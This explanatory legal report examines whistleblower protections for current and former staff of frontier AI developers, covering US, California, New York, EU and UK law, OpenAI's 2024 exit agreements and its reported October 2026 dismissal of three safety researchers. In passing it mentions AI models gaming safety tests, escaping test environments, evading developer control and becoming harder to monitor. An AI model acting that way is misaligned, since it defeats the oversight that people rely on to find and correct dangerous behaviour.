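The most useful legal protection for a former insider is section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2016. It gives individuals immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official. They must be acting solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

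The suspicion does not have to be correct. The section also protects a person who discloses a secret in a court document filed under seal, and it lets someone who sues over retaliation use the secret in that case under similar precautions. Contractors and consultants count as employees for these purposes. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that does not do so cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to notify, so a lawyer should check the papers for the notice.

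The immunity has large gaps. It covers only trade secret law, so a company can still sue for breach of contract. Journalists, nonprofit evaluators, and the staff of UK AISI and the EU AI Office do not count as officials under it. It also does not excuse unlawful access to the material. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says she opened an executive's email by accident because of an IT error and reported it within minutes, according to Koch. Someone who went looking for such an email after losing the right to see it would be in a much weaker legal position.

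The second opening is for disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. SEC Rule 21F-17, in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from impeding direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such communication counts as impeding. The rule exempts agreements about certain information from the legal representation of a client, so it does not free former employees to disclose a company's privileged email.

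The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In September 2023, the SEC charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, over separation agreements that made some departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards (SEC, 2023). Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 over a similar clause in May 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, notes that the SEC found a violation regardless of whether Foot Locker had ever enforced the clause, and that the company had removed it before SEC staff contacted the company. The Foot Locker case was the first of its kind under the SEC's current chair, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026).

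Bishop's *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* questions whether the SEC can have authority over everybody, as the rule's wording implies. For AI developers, the subject of a former employee's report to the SEC is a bigger limit. An unsafe model is not a securities violation, but lying to investors about its safety may be, even at a private company. The rule will matter more once the big developers have public shareholders.

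Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to let a company use settlement agreements to stop employees from talking to the agency that investigates workplace discrimination. This principle can protect a witness against contract claims, which section 1833(b) does not cover, but the witness finds out whether it applies only after being sued. In *Cafasso*, the judges declined to decide whether such an exception existed for whistleblowers who take documents.

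### When a danger breaks no law

These openings all work best when somebody may have broken a law. A researcher might honestly believe that a new model is dangerous but be unable to name a statute the company has violated. Section 1833(b) would then not protect her if she took trade secrets to an official. CAISI's staff are federal officials, but briefing them on how a developer trains its models to pass safety tests is not necessarily reporting a suspected violation.

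California has narrowed the gap with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers to use contracts to stop certain safety staff from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no violation has occurred. But it defines both the staff and the danger narrowly, and applying it to people who have already left requires care, as the next section discusses.

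Another way around the gap is to look for a broken public promise. If a company has told the public that it tests every model in a certain way and does not, the practice may be deceptive as well as dangerous. Officials are now looking for this kind of evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that California's attorney general has issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI. In either case, a former employee with relevant knowledge would know which office to approach.

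None of these protections helps someone who takes information to an outside safety group. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has argued for stronger whistleblower protection, told his followers after the OpenAI dismissals that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private AI safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

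### Confidentiality clauses in the EU and the UK

European Union law limits these contracts more directly. Under the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, a person who reports a breach of the EU laws it covers is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive this right. The directive covers former workers, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so many dangerous practices that break no American law could violate the law in Europe.

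The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also goes further than section 1833(b). Its exception for revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest is not limited to reports to officials. But the Whistleblower Directive does not affect legal privilege or the protection of classified information, and it protects disclosure to the public only under stricter conditions, such as an imminent danger or a failure to act on an earlier report.

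In the United Kingdom, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Disclosing a danger to someone's health or safety can qualify even if no law has been broken. The worker must also tell the right recipient, usually the employer, a legal adviser or a regulator on an official list. UK AISI was not on that list in 2025, so telling the institute may not give a worker the same protection as telling a listed regulator.

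English judges have sometimes allowed publication too. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), two former technicians at a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave newspapers internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal lifted an injunction against publishing them because drivers might have been wrongly convicted, even though the company had not necessarily done anything wrong. The documents fairly closely resemble an internal safety test of an AI model. But a researcher who has worked only in San Francisco under a California contract cannot count on European or British rules in an American court.

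### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise silence and made the equity they had already earned depend on it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the reporter Kelsey Piper's first article, in which she wrote that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it. In a separation letter, OpenAI told people with vested units that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Vox found that the company offered nothing in return for the promise of silence beyond what these people had already earned.

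In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. California requires employers to allow at least five business days for legal advice on such agreements, so the deadline itself may have been lawful. But when one employee asked for another week and a second asked for two more, company representatives resisted. They warned the second employee that not signing could affect their equity.

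After one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company arranges for staff to sell their shares. He would have kept his equity but might have been unable to sell it for years.

OpenAI's authority for this came from the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled staff equity. Under those papers, OpenAI could cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and had absolute discretion over who could take part in tender offers. Sam Altman signed them in April 2023.

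Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement clause. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he wrote at the time that it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He also pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. His refusal therefore left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, which matters when reading his later testimony.

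Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, saying that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman's signature makes it hard to attribute the terms to junior staff alone, though he may have signed without reading every clause.

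Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore presumably kept his. OpenAI also released most former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, except those it had promised not to criticise in return.

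OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. In a July 2024 *Letter to OpenAI*, five senators asked the company to commit to removing any other provisions it could use to penalise people who raised concerns, including control over tender offers. OpenAI's reply repeated that it would not cancel equity, which did not address the senators' request.

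In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
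- The agreements, which allegedly broke securities law, were themselves confidential.
- Staff had to waive whistleblower awards.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's non-disclosure contracts, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell current and former staff about their rights. OpenAI's reforms in May did not necessarily make the complaint pointless. The SEC sanctioned the contractor KBR in 2015, in its first case of this kind, even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording.

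The complaint became public in July through the office of Senator Chuck Grassley. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). In a letter of 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations since 2023, and how many times employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities. OpenAI had not provided documents his staff had requested earlier, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency.

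As of late 2026, the SEC does not appear to have penalized OpenAI over the agreements. This is weak evidence that the agreements were lawful, because the SEC can close an inquiry without announcing it. Press coverage led OpenAI to change the terms within a week. The formal complaint has had no visible result so far, though it may have made other companies' lawyers more careful.

### The right to warn

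On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. Seven of the signatories were former OpenAI employees, four still worked there, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees.

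The signatories wanted companies to end non-disparagement terms that cover risk-related concerns and to stop threatening vested equity over such criticism. They also wanted a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, but accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists.

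The companies have done the most to meet the first request. OpenAI told senators in 2024 that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use such clauses to stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses existed. Google DeepMind appears to have made no comparable pledge.

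On the second, companies have mostly built internal channels. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that includes an anonymous hotline. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was still the only one of the seven developers it assessed to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. California now requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal process. None of these measures provides the independent recipient the signatories wanted, and a former employee may have trouble using a channel designed for current staff.

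The third request has fared worse at OpenAI. According to Koch, Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes that this was the reason. But the limits it places on staff contact with Apollo Research's embedded assessors are hard to reconcile with what the signatories asked for. Constantin reports that the House Democrats also asked Altman, in their October letter, to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

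No major developer appears to have accepted the fourth request. It is the hardest to accept because a company would have to tolerate a breach of contract whenever an employee judged that its internal process had failed.

### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep secrets. Their training methods are expensive to develop, and a rival could copy some of them from a short description. Foreign governments want them too, and details of security systems can help an attacker. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information behind the OpenAI dismissals concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had a legitimate interest in controlling it even if the researchers meant well.

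Insiders can also be a threat. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A company cannot easily operate if each employee may decide which secrets the public interest requires them to share.

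These arguments are strong against publication but much weaker against telling a regulator. Federal employees who improperly reveal a company's trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison, and freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets from release. A regulator also has no competing product. The remaining worry is that the government could be hacked. In 2020 Russian hackers got into systems at the Commerce Department, which now houses CAISI. That risk is a reason for agencies to collect only what they need and store it securely, but it does not justify a contract that makes staff ask their employer before they speak to the government.

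### Sorting six things a researcher knows

Suppose a safety researcher has just left a developer in San Francisco. She suspects the company has misled the public about a safety test's results, which may violate SB 53, and she wants to report it. The table sorts six things she knows by who she can probably tell lawfully.

| What she knows | Her own lawyer | A federal or California official | An evaluator or reporter |
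|---|---|---|---|
| A test result that contradicts the company's public claims | Yes | Yes, in confidence | No, unless already public |
| The model's architecture | Only what the report depends on | Only what the report depends on | No |
| An email from the company's counsel | Its date, sender and general subject | The same, but the contents only after a waiver or court ruling | No |
| A safety incident she witnessed | Yes | Yes, in confidence, if she suspects a violation or a catastrophic danger | No, unless already public |
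| Her opinion of management | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no exit clause forbids it and it reveals no confidential facts |
| A customer's data | A description | A description | No |

The test result is the easiest item to justify disclosing because it is the evidence of the suspected violation. The architecture is probably irrelevant, and her lawyer should remove any full description of it because the company could argue that she was not acting solely to report a violation.

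The lawyer should find out whether the company reported the safety incident. SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so failing to report this one may be a second violation. Disclosing the customer's data requires the most caution because the customer and the company both have rights in it.

The table would change if she wanted to talk to UK AISI. Section 1833(b) would not cover a direct disclosure to the institute, and she might need an export licence to share the architecture. She would do better to report to an American official first and let the two governments decide what to share.

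## Protecting current and former staff from retaliation

A researcher may lose her job for telling an official something she had a right to disclose. Trade secret immunity stops a company from suing her over the secret, but the company could still dismiss her, give her a bad reference or leave her out of the next share sale. Anti-retaliation laws deal with those harms. In the United States, workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and several other industries each have a federal anti-retaliation law for their industry, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). AI workers still had no such law in August 2026, so most of them depended on state law.

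### What an anti-retaliation law has to settle

Laws against retaliation always cover employees but often exclude contractors, even though developers use contractors for safety work such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses. These laws usually exclude directors too, although a former board member can know more about a company's decisions than most of its engineers.

Many statutes use only the word "employee", which makes it unclear whether they protect people who have left. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a case about a bad reference, the Supreme Court held that the word included former employees in the retaliation section of a federal discrimination law. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether it also includes them in the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the government. A lawyer therefore has to check each statute separately.

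The law also has to specify what a report may be about. Some laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, while others also protect reports of serious danger. Most require a reasonable belief that the report is true, so a whistleblower who makes an honest mistake keeps her protection. Protection also depends on who receives the report. Most laws cover reports to a supervisor or a government body, but few cover reports to the press.

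Most disputes then depend on the burden of proof. Under the ordinary rule, a worker has to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. Many whistleblower laws use a test that is easier for the worker. She has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the decision, and the employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway.

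Cases under the easier test can still take years. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, in 2012 after he complained that the bank's traders were pressing him to skew his reports. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not have to prove that UBS had meant to retaliate. In 2025 an appeals court set aside his jury verdict a second time because of how the trial judge had explained the word "contributing".

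Finally, a law against retaliation needs to provide a timely remedy. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate his retaliation complaint. Another three years passed before his deposition, and he died by suicide before it was finished. Wilson and colleagues want AI workers to be able to go to federal court if the department has not decided their complaints within 180 days.

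### California

SB 53 has two levels of protection. The first protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to a government agency, because California's older whistleblower statute already covers reports of illegal conduct. This covers a good deal, since SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

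Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only the team that deals with catastrophic risk. The Legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Outside evaluators are not protected either.

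The danger also has to be very large. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
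- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the second description and arguably the third, but it killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. An employee who had predicted exactly that attack might not have met the threshold. She would have needed only reasonable cause for her belief about the scale, even if it proved wrong, but few people can confidently estimate the damage from an unprecedented accident.

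Employees also need to choose carefully whom they tell. A covered employee can report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services, the state body that receives incident reports, is not on the list, so reporting to it is risky for someone who cannot name a violation. LawAI also questions how much a report to the attorney general would achieve, since the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law.

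SB 53 does not mention former employees. An employee who made a report and faced retaliation after leaving has a reasonable claim, but someone who first speaks up after leaving has a weaker one, because she no longer has any responsibilities at the company. She has a stronger case against a confidentiality clause that blocks these reports. If she signed it in 2026 while she was a covered employee, it was already unlawful, and her resignation should not make it valid, though no court appears to have decided the point.

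The burden of proof favours the worker, who can also ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a large developer, which the law defines as a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A damages award that included lost equity might be a stronger deterrent.

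When someone makes a report through a large developer's anonymous internal channel, the company must update that person every month and brief directors and officers every quarter. An officer accused in the report does not get the briefing, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. The company must also give staff written notice of their rights each year and have them acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An investigator can ask for those acknowledgements, which would show what staff knew about their rights and perhaps whom the company considered covered.

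LawAI found that staff may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. A person could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim for retaliation.

### New York

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, suits former insiders much better, although it was not written with AI in mind. Since 2022 its definition of an employee has expressly included former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of illegal conduct and of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and sets no minimum number of deaths. Reports can go to Congress, courts, or federal, state and local agencies.

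Section 740 also forbids action that would damage a former employee's current or future employment, as well as threats to contact the immigration authorities, which matters in an industry with so many foreign researchers. A worker can ask for a jury trial, back pay and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages. But the statute does not shift the burden of proof as SB 53 does. A worker must also normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, though there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent or she reasonably fears that the company would destroy evidence.

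The RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature dropped a whistleblower section from an early version of the bill, so protection comes from section 740 instead. Once the act is in force, section 740 will cover employees in New York who report breaches of it, because they will be reporting illegal conduct. The main obstacle is that most frontier researchers work in California.

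### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers more people than any American law. It protects former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and members of a company's board, including non-executive directors. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of a whistleblower's report. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of a similar rule a real gap in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

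The European Commission opened a reporting tool for the AI Office in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask the sender questions without learning who they are. The EU Whistleblower Directive did not cover the AI Act for the tool's first eight months, so people who used the tool to report breaches of the act during that time were not guaranteed protection from retaliation.

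The directive protects reports of breaches, including likely future ones and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, but it doesn't protect reports of danger alone. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did. This is the strongest rule on motive in these laws. However, national courts apply it, and someone employed in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool without gaining any protection against her American employer.

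In the United Kingdom, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the employment legislation discussed in the previous section. The protection covers workers, including agency staff and some contractors but not usually non-executive directors. English courts and tribunals have extended it to people who have left their jobs. *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006) concerned harm an employer inflicts after the job ends, and *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) concerned a disclosure the worker made after leaving. Compensation has no upper limit.

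A worker who makes a disclosure to a body that is not on the official list of regulators has to meet extra conditions. Among other things, she must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with three other Republicans and three Democrats. Its main advance would be to protect reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security flaws that could let a foreign country steal a model. The reports would have to go to appropriate officials or people inside the company, and no contract could waive the right to make them. Bullock and Arnold note that fears of highly speculative future harms would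 probably not qualify.

For decades, a similarly worded standard has applied to federal employees who report dangers, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The wtfvote.us tracker page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

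In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical terms in an amendment to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment covers contractors. Amendments are often dropped when the two chambers settle the final text, so a lawyer should check the act itself before advising anyone to rely on these protections.

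The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues praise it with more reservations than the other two proposals. A federal act might displace state AI laws, in which case it could remove SB 53's protections while adding new ones.

### One report under eight laws and bills

Suppose a researcher left a developer three months ago. She tells a government agency in the place where she worked that an unreleased model is weakly contained and could escape its test environment. As far as she knows, the company has broken no law. The table shows how she would fare under each law if the company then retaliated. It assumes that Congress has passed the bills in their current form.

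| Law or bill | Latest status | Who is covered | What a report may concern | Who may receive it | Burden and remedy | The researcher's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety-related employees; former staff not mentioned | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, superiors, some colleagues | Employer must justify itself once a link is shown; damages, injunction, legal fees | Doubtful: she has left, and the danger may be too small |
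| New York Labor Law section 740 | In force; current form since 2022 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisor or public body | Worker must prove the link; back pay, possible punitive damages | Probably protected, if she first tried to tell the company |
| New York RAISE Act | Due in force January 2027 | No whistleblower terms | None | None | None | No protection from this act |
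| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, board members, some relatives | A breach of listed EU law | Employer, authorities; the public under stricter conditions | Retaliation presumed; full compensation | Not protected, unless she reasonably suspected a breach |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | In force since 1999 | Current and former workers, some contractors | Illegal conduct, or danger to health or safety, among others | Employer, legal adviser, listed regulator; others under stricter conditions | Employer usually has to explain its reason; uncapped compensation | Possibly protected; harder if she told UK AISI |
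| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | In committee since May 2025 | Current and former employees | A violation, a security flaw, or a substantial and specific danger | Officials or people inside the company | Contributing-factor test; reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Protected |
| Defence bill amendment | Offered June 2026; pending in August | As S. 1792, plus contractors | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Protected |
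| Great American AI Act | Draft as of August 2026 | AI workers; details could change | Partly similar to S. 1792 | Inside the company and outside it | Reasonable belief is enough; no forced arbitration | Uncertain until the wording is final |

Current law would protect her best in New York, but she very likely worked in California. If she did, her lawyer should look hard for a violation before she contacts anyone. Weak containment may contradict something in the company's published safety framework, in which case the older California statute could apply however large or small the danger. Even then, the statute might not protect someone who has already left the company.

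The remedies of reinstatement and double back pay also suit her badly, because they are designed for someone the company dismissed. She resigned, so she needs a court to protect her shares, references and next job.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had come from Anthropic and worked on monitorability, or how well people can detect trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. He was trying to find out why OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

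Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. At OpenAI he tested models for misaligned behaviour, took part in the same investigation and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Wang led a team at UK AISI before helping to run OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that took up the idea.

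The trouble seems to have begun on 1 September, when The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated this as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

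The team reportedly found conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, with disappearing messages switched on. OpenAI suspected the three of passing him details of its model designs. Redwood had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation with OpenAI's permission, so contact with its staff was not suspicious in itself. The disappearing messages are harder to interpret. They prevent an employer from checking what its staff have shared, but many people use them routinely, and people who fear their employer have another reason to use them.

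OpenAI has publicly explained the firings only in general terms. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust. It later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including multiple violations, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made.

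The researchers say OpenAI objected in private to Korbak's communication with METR, Balesni's contacts with outside safety organisations and Wang's access to an executive's email. Korbak says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that a security guard walked him out. Wang says she had asked the IT department to remove her access once she no longer needed it.

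In the letter they published on 8 October, Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of The Information's article. They argue that the article damaged their own efforts to persuade companies to limit unmonitorable designs, which is a fairly good reason to believe them. According to the letter, Balesni regularly checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also say that colleagues were repeating rumours about a memo to the board that OpenAI had never raised with them.

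The letter does not mention the phones or the disappearing messages, or settle whether Balesni removed enough from the documents he shared. Careful people could disagree about what is sensitive in a note on monitorability, especially when, in the letter's words, "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI has the documents and could show at least a regulator which rule each person broke, but it had not done so publicly when news of the dispute emerged.

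On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three dismissed staff had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

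Answers to the October letter were due by 13 November, but no reply appears to have become public by early December. Rep. Greg Casar had already called the company's August reply to an earlier letter insufficient (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). The October letter has no legal force because the signatories wrote as individual members, and only a committee or the full House can issue a subpoena.

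### Why motive is hard to prove

It can be hard to tell whether a dismissal is retaliation, because a company will seldom record that it wants to punish a critic, and critics can also break rules. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Sayidali and colleagues say the dismissal came within weeks of her objection, and that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to the website of the radio station KFGO.

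The timing supports her account, but it would look the same if a colleague had happened to complain that month. An outsider cannot tell which account is right without seeing the complaint and learning who investigated it. Her case differs from the October dismissals because she had objected to a particular product, so a court could identify a report and ask whether it influenced the decision. The three researchers had mostly argued for general principles and worked with outsiders.

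That difference could defeat a claim by the three before motive was considered. METR and Redwood are private organisations, so disclosures to them are not protected under SB 53. Balesni did discuss monitorability with directors and senior executives, who are the right recipients, but he would have to show that he warned them of a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Even if OpenAI admitted that it dismissed him for talking to outsiders, it might not have broken SB 53.

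If a protected report did exist, the contributing-factor test would help the claimant. OpenAI would have to prove clearly that it would have dismissed the person for the information breach alone. Its treatment of other staff would be important evidence. In April 2024 it dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI could cite these dismissals as proof that it enforces its rules consistently, while a claimant could call them an earlier example of the same retaliation. Records of how OpenAI treated staff outside the safety teams who shared similar documents would be more informative than either argument.

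An investigator should find out who made the decision, what that person knew about the report, and when the inquiry into the employee began. A leak inquiry that started before the report is good evidence for the company, while changing explanations are good evidence for the employee. Korbak's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statements about the reason for his dismissal. He says the only reason he heard was his communication with METR, while the company told Fortune of a broader pattern and did not link the dismissals to METR. But his account of a private meeting is uncorroborated, and a manager may have explained the decision badly.

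Milder punishment is even harder to detect. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who expected that using official reporting channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A researcher who loses access to the best projects might never learn whether her report was the reason. Some people speak out and keep their jobs, though. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn while working at Google DeepMind and stayed at the company, according to the whistleblower support group AIWI.

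### Retaliation that follows people out of the door

A company has fewer ways to hurt a former employee than a current one, but several of them can cost her a lot of money. A lawsuit for breach of contract can be expensive to defend even if she wins. The EU directive lets her ask a court to dismiss such a suit on the basis of her report. American law is less direct. Several employment statutes treat a baseless lawsuit as retaliation, but she normally has to pay a lawyer to prove it was baseless. A support fund or an insurer that will pay for her defence can therefore help her more than a strong legal argument.

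An employer can retaliate privately by giving a bad reference or blacklisting someone. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their senior staff know one another, so a private remark could close off much of a researcher's career. The EU directive expressly names both practices as forms of retaliation. Section 740 covers harm to future employment, and *Robinson*, which involved a bad reference, is a helpful precedent under other American laws. But it is hard to prove what someone said in a private conversation. A former employee can at least ask for a written reference before she makes her report, and keep it.

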